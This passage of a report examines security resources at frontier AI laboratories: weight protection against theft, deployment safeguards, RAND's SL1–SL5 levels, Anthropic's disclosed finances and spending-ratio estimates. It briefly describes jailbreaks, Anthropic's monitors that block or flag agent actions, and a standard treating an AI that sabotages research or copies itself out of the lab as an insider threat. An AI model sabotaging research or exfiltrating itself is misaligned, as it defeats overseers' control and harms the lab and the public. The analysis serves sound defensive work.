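# Security resources at frontier AI laboratories, and whether AI security needs more investment

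## What laboratory security teams protect, and from whom

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They face two kinds of attacker. Some want the model itself, to run it or tamper with it outside its maker's control. Others try to use it through its ordinary interface to help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. Some researchers think the laboratories defend themselves poorly against both because they put too little money, staff, computing power and time into the work. Others doubt that money is what the laboratories lack, or expect attackers to offset whatever the defenders add. A lack of resources may explain weak defences against one kind of attack but not the other, since different people handle them with different tools.

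### Two jobs under one name

"AI security" covers both weight security and safeguards. Weight security protects a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code and internal systems around them from theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. Safeguards stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help by training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use.

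Weight security fails when, for example, a disgruntled engineer copies the weights and passes them to a foreign company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, counts one clear leak of a leading model and a second, more debatable one, neither of which could be undone. The count is based on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Whoever receives leaked weights avoids the cost of training, which according to RAND was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word).

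Safeguards can fail without a break-in. For example, someone with an undergraduate biology degree and an ordinary account could get help with a pathogen by sending the model a jailbreak, an input that gets it to answer a request its safeguards should block. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

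Safeguards against misuse depend on secure weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that whoever steals a model can strip out its safety training. The AI company Magic's safety policy likewise describes refusal training and monitoring as generally contingent on the model staying in the company's possession. But securing the weights does not strengthen the safeguards, and a good jailbreak will still work on a model that no one can steal. RAND left the misuse of legitimate interfaces out of its study, so a laboratory's standing on RAND's scale does not indicate how easily its models can be jailbroken.

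The two jobs overlap somewhat. RAND counts imitating a model by learning from its answers as a threat to the weights, even though an outsider may do this using only the public interface. Limits on how much one account can ask and checks for suspicious queries therefore serve both jobs.

Company policies mostly treat the security of model weights separately from safeguards on deployed models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which has separate entries for the two. Eleven of the policies cover weight security, and all twelve cover safeguards on deployed models. European rules make the same distinction. In an analysis of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, ALLAI (2025) distinguishes safety mitigations, such as filtering training data or releasing a model in stages, from security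 mitigations, which depend on a "Security Goal" that the developer specifies.

The laboratories also divide this work between different staff. The chief information security officer is responsible for protecting the weights, along with the company's laptops, offices and suppliers. Safeguards staff, who train filters, look for jailbreaks and investigate abusive accounts, work more closely with research and product teams. Anthropic's safety roadmap has separate goals for "Security" and "Safeguards". This division is probably why the two budgets so rarely appear together. Much of the security budget would exist at any large software company and protects payroll records as well as weights, while safeguards spending is largely counted under research salaries and the computing bill for serving customers. Anyone who wants a single figure for "AI security" has to decide how much of each to include,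 and two careful analysts could reach very different totals.

### The attackers, ranked by means

RAND classifies attackers by the capabilities they can bring to a single operation, regardless of motive. The same group can therefore fall into different classes in different operations. For example, skilled hackers who try one trick on thousands of targets rank lower than they would if they spent months on one company. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

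| Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicate, terrorist group or industrial spies | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
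| State, standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| State, top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are hard to place in this ranking because an employee has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the laboratory. RAND puts them in the SL3 class, reasoning that a robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as one against the syndicate, though the measures only partly overlap. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once models can automate AI research, every developer have controls that bind even its own chief executive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati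 and colleagues, 2026) classes an AI system that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory as a distinct form of insider threat.

RAND's scheme puts industrial espionage by rival companies in the same class as organised crime. A rival backed by a government belongs in a higher class. A company's security policy can cover "states" and still leave out the state operations that worry people most. For example, the 2025 Anthropic security standard that METR quotes listed criminal groups, corporate spies and employees as attackers it should withstand, but included state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted methods.

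The ranking of attackers is different for safeguards, because an amateur who could never get into a data centre can open a chat window. These attackers differ mainly in how long they can keep trying and what they can do with an answer. Anthropic distinguishes individuals and small groups with basic technical training, well-funded teams (such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities), and users backed by a leading state. It asks for safeguards that are harder to get around for each successive group. Unlike RAND, it gives no headcounts or operating budgets for most of these groups, and safeguards still lack a scale as widely used as SL1 to SL5.

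### RAND's five security levels

RAND built the scale from a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. Each level has a goal, which names the class of attacker the system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimates are the minimum needed to meet that goal. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

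SL1 should stop amateurs. A company can meet most of the requirements by buying reputable commercial products, turning on multifactor authentication and keeping its software up to date.

SL2 is meant to defend against professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. It consists mainly of good industry practice applied without gaps, and it requires storing weights on servers rather than staff laptops. The benchmark doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

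At SL3, a laboratory must defend against criminal syndicates and its own employees. Fewer people may access the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. The benchmark requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, each of which can run more than a hundred such operations a year. The number of security layers rises to four, and defenders build the most critical protections into hardware instead of trusting software.

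SL5 concerns the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND judged it out of reach in 2024.

The goal for the highest level, SL5, is worded more cautiously than the rest. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. Even "likely" is a weaker assurance than it sounds when attackers can try repeatedly. If a system has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40 per cent.

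RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Specialists therefore dispute the value of paying for SL4, which makes it hard to say how much a laboratory should spend.

Companies now use the scale mostly to set targets. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that could give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate it. It added that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 for such models. In April 2026, Google DeepMind replaced that version with version 3.1, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s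 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update raises the security level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2.

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, and for models that automate research in key fields. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a laboratory that held back alone might fall behind.

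Two further projects extend the scale. A draft standard (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues) from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with laboratory security staff and wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, covers research software and the data flowing into and out of models as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out parallel levels for the techniques and know-how behind the models, which are harder to contain because they can leak in a conversation. A company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2, so a claim of "SL4" needs to specify what it covers. RAND also never meant its benchmarks as a compliance regime. A laboratory's statement of its own level is an opinion unless outsiders have checked it, and outside estimates are informal too.

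### What can run short

Five resources go into this work, and a shortage of any of them can hold it back.

Money pays for equipment, contractors, salaries and red teams, the people a company hires or invites to attack its systems and find the weaknesses.

Skilled staff are scarce because few people have done this kind of work. RAND's SL3 benchmark specifies a security team with concrete experience of advanced, persistent attackers, and SL4 specifies experience with intelligence agencies.

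Laboratories are short of computing power even when they have plenty of cash. A filter that reads every message is usually itself a model, and it runs on chips that could otherwise train the next product or serve customers. Safeguards therefore compete with capability spending, the money and computing power that go into making models more capable.

Lead time matters most at the upper security levels. Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to measures that take years, such as secure buildings and security features in AI chips. A laboratory that wants those chip features has to approach the chipmaker before the design is final.

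Security precautions slow a laboratory's research when they get in its researchers' way, and this loss doesn't appear in any security budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to be minimal at the two lowest security levels and noticeable at the third, and they think the top two would probably reshape how an organisation works. RAND's experts disagreed about one such precaution, limiting how many people may have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

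In economics, the binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits a result. Suppose a laboratory wants to rebuild its internal systems to a higher standard, and each system takes $2 million and three specialists for a year. With $20 million and nine specialists, the laboratory can afford ten systems that year but staff only three. Doubling the budget to $40 million would not change that, but hiring three more specialists would let it finish a fourth system with no increase in the project budget. Staff are the binding constraint, so a critic who looked only at the budget would recommend the wrong remedy.

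For simplicity, the example assumes that a laboratory cannot use money to get more specialists. In practice it can raise salaries, train people or hire a contractor, which relieves the shortage at some price and after some delay. Money does much less to speed up construction, and it cannot make researchers like working in a sealed room. So people who say that laboratories should spend more and people who say that money is not the problem may agree about what is scarce today but disagree about how quickly money could buy it.

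The robustness of a laboratory's security, meaning the effort, time or money an attacker must spend before it fails, depends mostly on its weakest defence. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If a forgotten second copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server, spending more on the well-guarded server adds almost nothing, because the attacker will target the forgotten copy.

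## How security spending compares with spending on capabilities

Whether a lack of money is what limits security depends partly on how much the laboratories have and how they spend it. Anthropic's revenue and computing bill are now public, but its security budget is not. The ratios of safety to capability spending cited in the debate therefore rest mostly on guesses about safety spending, the smaller of the two numbers.

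### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A week later it added third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing it as a $1 trillion public company.

Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16,956 million, about twelve times the figure for the same months of 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue for the whole first half of 2026 was $16,286 million. Operating expenses rose even faster, to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing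 power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

Computing power, or compute, is the largest cost. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 per cent of its revenue, up from 48 per cent in the previous quarter, according to a brief report by the Chinese business outlet 钛媒体, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Its bill for all of 2023 was $433 million. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing more slowly, roughly tripling each year.

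Anthropic currently has plenty of cash, but it has promised its suppliers far more. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. In the November amendment, purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A later filing raised the commitments to $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The cash on hand would cover less than a third of the amount due by then, and Anthropic has to find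 the rest from sales, loans or investors. It could easily pay another $100 million for security, but its security chief would be asking for the money at a company where every department can point to a shortage of chips.

Nolan's account of the quarter's costs covers compute, stock-based pay and donations, but includes no figure for security or safety. American rules do not require companies to publish one. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk, but not to disclose what they spend on it. The usual line for research and development would not separate defence from capabilities either, because it also includes most safeguards salaries.

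The published totals give a rough upper limit on what Anthropic spent on security outside compute and infrastructure. Subtracting compute and infrastructure ($9.9 billion) and the donation charge ($2.0 billion) leaves about $5.6 billion of the quarter's operating expenses. If the categories don't overlap, that sum covers everything else the company pays for, including all its researchers, salespeople, lawyers and offices. The security team's wages and contractors are presumably a small part of it. Any security that Anthropic buys along with its computers is counted in the $9.9 billion instead.

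### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic has published one figure that bears more directly on how security spending compares with spending on capabilities. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic argued that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company hopes that outsiders could use such figures to check whether laboratories are keeping to an agreed slowdown.

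According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety research. Counting only the research and development done by AI, the share was about 12 per cent (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

Three choices keep the first figure, 6 per cent, low or narrow. Anthropic counts work that advances both safety and capabilities as capability work. It leaves out the compute that runs its safety classifiers (the input and output filters). The figure is also a share of research compute only, so it excludes the chips that serve customers from both the safety compute and the total. Anthropic calls the result conservative and notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute understates the share of effort.

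The 6 per cent figure is of limited use for assessing the two jobs of laboratory security. Protecting weights uses very few research chips, and Anthropic left out the classifiers, which need many. Research into better safeguards may well be included, alongside work on understanding models and getting them to behave as intended, which would be worth doing even if no one attacked a laboratory.

If all $9.9 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute and infrastructure bill had gone to research, safety research's 6 per cent share would have been $594 million. This is another upper limit, because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers. The calculation also assumes that one week in July was typical and that an hour on a chip costs the same whoever uses it. If only a third of the bill went to research, safety research would still have used nearly $200 million of compute in the quarter.

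Some defensive work is hard to classify. IT之家 also describes two systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One checks each action before the agent takes it, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions. The other reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a human reviewer. This monitoring counts as weight security if an agent might sabotage the laboratory, because it then protects against an insider. If the agent merely makes mistakes, it is quality control that any software company would pay for.

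Anthropic measured all this itself, and it describes the measures as prototypes. It plans to give outside evaluators enough access to verify them.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI do not appear to have published comparable shares of compute, or a security budget.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received its share, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. The pledge covered alignment research, so even if OpenAI had kept it, it would have been little guide to spending on preventing theft or jailbreaks. For OpenAI, figures are available only for the capabilities side of the comparison. *AI*, a newsletter comparison from September (Parekh, 2026),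 puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion.

Google DeepMind is harder to study because it belongs to Alphabet, whose accounts also cover search, advertising and cloud computing. Google's corporate security staff protect all of these businesses. Estimating how much of their work protects the Gemini models would require a rule for dividing it up, and Google has not published one.

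The evidence for xAI is thin and concerns staffing rather than spending. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades companies on safety, found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It based its grades on public material up to June 2026 and on a survey completed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. xAI did not complete the survey, so it may have no such team or may not have disclosed one. The finding also doesn't cover how many people work on securing xAI's servers.

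### Counting people

Headcounts seem to offer a way to compare spending when budget figures are missing. In the best-known recent estimate, published in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner carries roughly 250 to 400 passengers, so this suggests a few hundred people. Olson calls it a rough estimate of how the companies staff themselves and concludes that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

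The estimate covers safety staff, such as people who study whether a model deceives its users, and probably excludes engineers who manage the encryption keys for its weights. There seems to be no public count of security staff at the frontier laboratories, partly because companies hire outside firms to watch their networks at night and share security engineers between AI systems and everything else. A precise description of the team would also interest attackers. Anyone who counted from job titles on networking sites would miss the contractors and would have to decide whether a "trust and safety" analyst who bans abusive accounts is security staff, safety staff or customer support.

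Headcount is also an imperfect measure of security effort. One engineer who turns on hardware keys for the entire company protects thousands of accounts, and a classifier can screen every message automatically. But a few hundred people can run only so many separate projects at once, whatever the budget.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier models and their safeguards, is one of the best-funded public bodies in the field. In 2025 it put its funding at £66 million a year, a little under $90 million. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than that every day on average, at about $108 million. The institute also has access to publicly funded computers on top of its budget, and it doesn't guard anyone's weights. The comparison therefore concerns the resources for outside scrutiny of the laboratories, not how well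 they defend themselves.

### Why the circulating ratios are guesses

Critics of the laboratories often put the ratio of safety to capability spending near 1 to 100. Other estimates are higher. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a page on an online wiki, estimates that safety and alignment account for 5 to 8 per cent of Anthropic's costs, or $400 million to $700 million a year, compared with 1 to 3 per cent at its competitors.

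Estimates like the wiki's go out of date as costs grow. Its percentages and dollar amounts together imply total costs of between $8 billion and $9 billion a year. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 alone were about twice that. At that quarter's pace, they would be $70 billion a year, and the same $400 million to $700 million for safety would be between 0.6 and 1 per cent of the total. An analyst could start from the wiki's generous estimate, update only the costs, and arrive at the critics' ratio of 1 to 100. The amount spent on safety has surely changed too, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

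Comparing staff costs with computing costs gives a similar result. If 300 safety staff across the industry cost $1 million each per year, the total is $300 million, and its ratio to Anthropic's compute spending of close to $40 billion a year is about 1 to 130. But the $300 million covers the whole industry and excludes the chips that safety staff use, while the $40 billion covers only Anthropic and excludes salaries. For research compute alone, Anthropic's published share for safety gives a ratio of about 1 to 16.

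There is also no agreed category of spending to count. The wiki's safety line includes interpretability (research into what goes on inside a model), evaluations and Constitutional AI (a method of training a model to follow written principles). It does not mention protecting the weights, so the figure is not evidence about spending to prevent theft.

Much safety work also improves capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to help with a weapon and also makes it a better product. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for verifying a slowdown of AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026) count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, though they concede that a precise definition is hard to give. Their rule suits their purpose, because a company that wanted to evade a slowdown would relabel its research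 as safety, but it is too strict for judging how much a company does for safety.

Their invented example of a company's disclosure shows how the ratio of safety to capability research depends on what counts as safety, even when the company's use of compute stays the same. In the example, 64 per cent of compute goes to capability research, 4 per cent to other research, 4 per cent to safeguard classifiers and 19 per cent to serving customers. The remainder is idle or serves customers in ways that feed back into training. If only the other research counts as safety, the ratio is 1 to 16. Adding the classifiers makes it 1 to 8. If a quarter of the capability research also makes the models safer and is counted as safety instead, the ratio becomes 1 to 2.

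Such disclosures could be inaccurate even with a settled definition. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent when companies have reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, the possible error is larger than the entire share for other research in their example.

Renting from cloud providers also hides some security spending. A laboratory that rents computers also gets the provider's guards, locked buildings and some hardware protections. The provider recovers the cost of these in its prices, so the laboratory records it as compute, which most ratios count as capability spending. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud must include a good deal of security spending of this kind, though probably no one could say how much. Anthropic is also building its own dedicated infrastructure, which Nolan reports will replace some of the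 short-term rentals. As the company takes over security work that a cloud provider used to do, its recorded security spending may rise while its protection stays the same.

### Measuring a laboratory against ordinary firms

The labs' security spending can also be compared with that of other companies. IANS Research and Artico Search surveyed corporate security chiefs in 2024 and found that the average security budget was 0.69 per cent of revenue and 13.2 per cent of the IT budget.

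If Anthropic had spent 0.69 per cent of its revenue on security in the third quarter of 2026, as an ordinary firm of its size would, it would have spent $117 million. That is 1.2 per cent of the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure, or about 1 to 85, which is close to the ratio that critics call scandalous. The ratio is so lopsided partly because laboratories buy so much compute.

The other benchmark, security's share of IT spending, leads to the opposite conclusion. A laboratory's computers are literally IT, so applying the 13.2 per cent benchmark to a quarterly computing bill of $9.9 billion gives $1.3 billion a quarter for security. The table applies both benchmarks to a hypothetical laboratory with Anthropic's revenue and computing bill that spends $300 million a quarter on security.

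| Benchmark | Ordinary security budget for the quarter | Verdict on a laboratory that spends $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69% of revenue ($17.0 billion) | $117 million | Spends about two and a half times as much as ordinary firms |
| 13.2% of the IT budget, taken as the compute bill ($9.9 billion) | $1.3 billion | Spends less than a quarter as much as ordinary firms |

The first benchmark is probably too low for a laboratory, because the average firm in the survey owns nothing that a foreign intelligence service would spend years trying to copy. The second is almost certainly too high. A bank's IT budget covers thousands of different programs and devices, each of which someone has to secure, while a laboratory's compute bill covers enormous numbers of nearly identical chips, and guarding twice as many chips does not take twice as many people.

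Revenue also changes too fast to be a steady basis for comparison. At the same 0.69 per cent of revenue, Anthropic's ordinary security budget would have been $9.5 million in the third quarter of 2025. Tripling that over the following year would be very fast for a team that has to recruit specialists, but the result would still be about a quarter of the benchmark for 2026. A ratio based on commitments would be no steadier. It would have dropped by about two fifths between Parekh's September total for Anthropic of $517 billion and the $895.4 billion given in the November amendment, although the two totals may not count quite the same contracts.

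Surveys of this sort record what firms spend. How much a laboratory should spend depends on what it would lose in a breach and who is trying to attack it, and its revenue doesn't determine either one. A laboratory with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue and an equally capable model would attract much the same thieves, but the revenue benchmark would give it a security budget of about $12 million a quarter.

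## The case that laboratories spend too little on defence

A spending ratio cannot show that a laboratory spends too little, and the more careful critics don't rely on one. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capable attackers want the models.
2. The laboratories' present defences would not stop those attackers.
3. Known measures would help, and they cost money.
4. A laboratory has reasons to buy fewer of these measures than society needs, because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

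Two former laboratory employees made roughly this argument in 2024. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, called the problem solvable in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), but thought companies had too little incentive to solve it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was angrier in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that the leading laboratories "treat security as an afterthought" and compare themselves with technology startups when they should compare themselves with national defence projects. RAND concluded the same year that adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) makes the case again, this time about models that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help.

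### Who would want to steal a model

A state that steals a model avoids the cost of training it, but Aschenbrenner conceded that a stolen GPT-4 would have done little for China. He worried about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to develop a successor and catch up from far behind. Both sides would then be racing each other and would have no time left for safety.

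He thought protecting the techniques behind the models was even more urgent than protecting the weights, and predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but outsiders still can't tell whether he was right, because a competent intelligence service would keep its thefts secret.

The evidence that rivals want the models is stronger than the evidence that they have stolen one. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Imitating a model through its answers doesn't require a break-in, but it may become harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, reports that Anthropic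 expects stricter customer checks and defences against copying to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

The blogger considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If that is right, a criminal who wants a hacking tool has little reason to break into a laboratory. States that want the most capable model have more reason to do so, as do attackers who want models that laboratories keep to themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of internal model that would be worth stealing, including versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have trained to behave dangerously.

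### The security levels laboratories have reached

Anthropic has published the most about its own position. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic's August 2026 report still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers using novel chains of attacks from the scope of these protections. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher standard of defending against them. The protections are therefore somewhat below RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

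The August report lists ten security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so readers can't tell which controls have known gaps.

Anthropic's published timetable supports the critics. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic calls it plausible that its models will be able to automate research as soon as early 2027. It recommends roughly SL4 security at that point. The roadmap's target date for the main hardening programme is July 2027, by which Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that it does not equate with SL4. Anthropic expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by the time such models arrive, but on its own dates they could arrive months before the hardening is finished.

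The other companies have mostly published targets. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels for future models without stating what level the company has reached. In 2024 Aschenbrenner reported that DeepMind had placed itself at level 0 on its own earlier scale of 0 to 4.

Outsiders' estimates of the laboratories' security are informal. In February 2024 Ladish gave an "informed guess" that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. Two years later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 and noted that Anthropic had adopted a few SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run on some systems. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, although it enforces this limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. Neither estimate comes from testing the companies' defences. If both are right, the laboratories have risen by one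 level at most while their models have become far more valuable to steal.

### What reviews of the safety frameworks found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed review of what companies promise. It scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

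Measures against theft and unauthorised access varied more than any other kind of protection.

| Company | Score for security measures |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% |
| Microsoft | 49% |
| Anthropic | 40% |
| OpenAI | 40% |
| Meta | 10% |
| xAI | 0% |
| Naver | 0% |

The policies contained little proof that the measures would work. Amazon scored 50 per cent for proof because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its controls. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for having outsiders check their security, and each scored 25 per cent for it. OpenAI scored 10 per cent for its security thresholds because it did not say how much protection would be enough.

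The policies were also imprecise about misuse. No company scored above 40 per cent for its safeguards on deployed models, and none set a measurable target, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

These scores are based on what each company wrote about its security. Amazon did well partly because it wrote nearly three pages of details, such as the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which would earn zero even if its servers were well guarded. The review dates from December 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the policies it scored. It is therefore weak evidence of how strong any company's defences are, though it does give good reason to think that the public cannot check them.

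The scores don't show a shortage of money either, because writing a precise commitment costs very little. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied its peers' best practice on every criterion. A company might leave its promises vague because it expects the measures themselves to be expensive, or because it wants to stay free to change its mind.

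### What more spending would buy

The critics can point to measures that work in a known way. One is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief with an outgoing connection of 100 megabytes a second could copy them in under six hours. At 1 megabyte a second, the copying would take 23 days, giving the defenders that long to notice. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into the physical connection, so that it holds even if every other defence fails. They also propose metal-shielded racks, and encryption devices from two different suppliers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

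Laboratories could also make cheaper improvements. Aschenbrenner thought they could protect themselves much better against ordinary economic espionage by copying secretive trading firms, which keep their methods private even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can afford the middle levels of security. In a post on its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place without waiting for competitors and at reasonable cost, though it doubted that the same would be true of higher levels.

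Anthropic's security team also grew quickly once the company made security a priority. According to Ladish, it had two part-time members in 2022 and a few dozen people by early 2024, with plans to double again.

The cost of SL5, the highest level, is much less certain. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the estimate was not well calibrated, and AI companies were then a small fraction of their present size. A third of Anthropic's operating expenses, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, would be about $23 billion a year. That is surely too much, because the budget has grown mainly through purchases of computing power, and security costs do not rise in proportion to those.

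*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for the industry to invest more in security research and publish the results. It notes that plenty of money is available from people and organisations connected to the companies, as well as from the companies' own budgets. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy, and some 600 current and former OpenAI staff reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. The essay also suggests that companies could limit costs by first protecting their most dangerous internal models to at least SL4 strength, then extending that protection to everything else.

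There is some direct evidence that security projects compete for resources. In an archive of its *Previous goals*, Anthropic says it postponed part of a project on extreme security from May to September 2026 to free people and resources for more immediate hardening. In October it reported that it had built prototypes to test how much isolated systems would slow its researchers, but had set aside the matching physical controls in favour of other work. A larger security budget might have let it do both, though Anthropic's explanation is as consistent with a shortage of specialists as with a shortage of money.

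Other failures would have cost little to prevent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months Anthropic let data-labelling contractors use its models without the usual biological filters. The same setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. Someone needed to check that setting, and more staff might have made that more likely, but so might a better checklist.

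One of Ladish's own examples also raises a problem for the premise, because it shows that a wealthy and motivated defender can fail. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter and had strong reasons to protect it, but China still obtained many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure contractors. Ladish uses the case to show how capable state attackers are.

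### The Gordon-Loeb model

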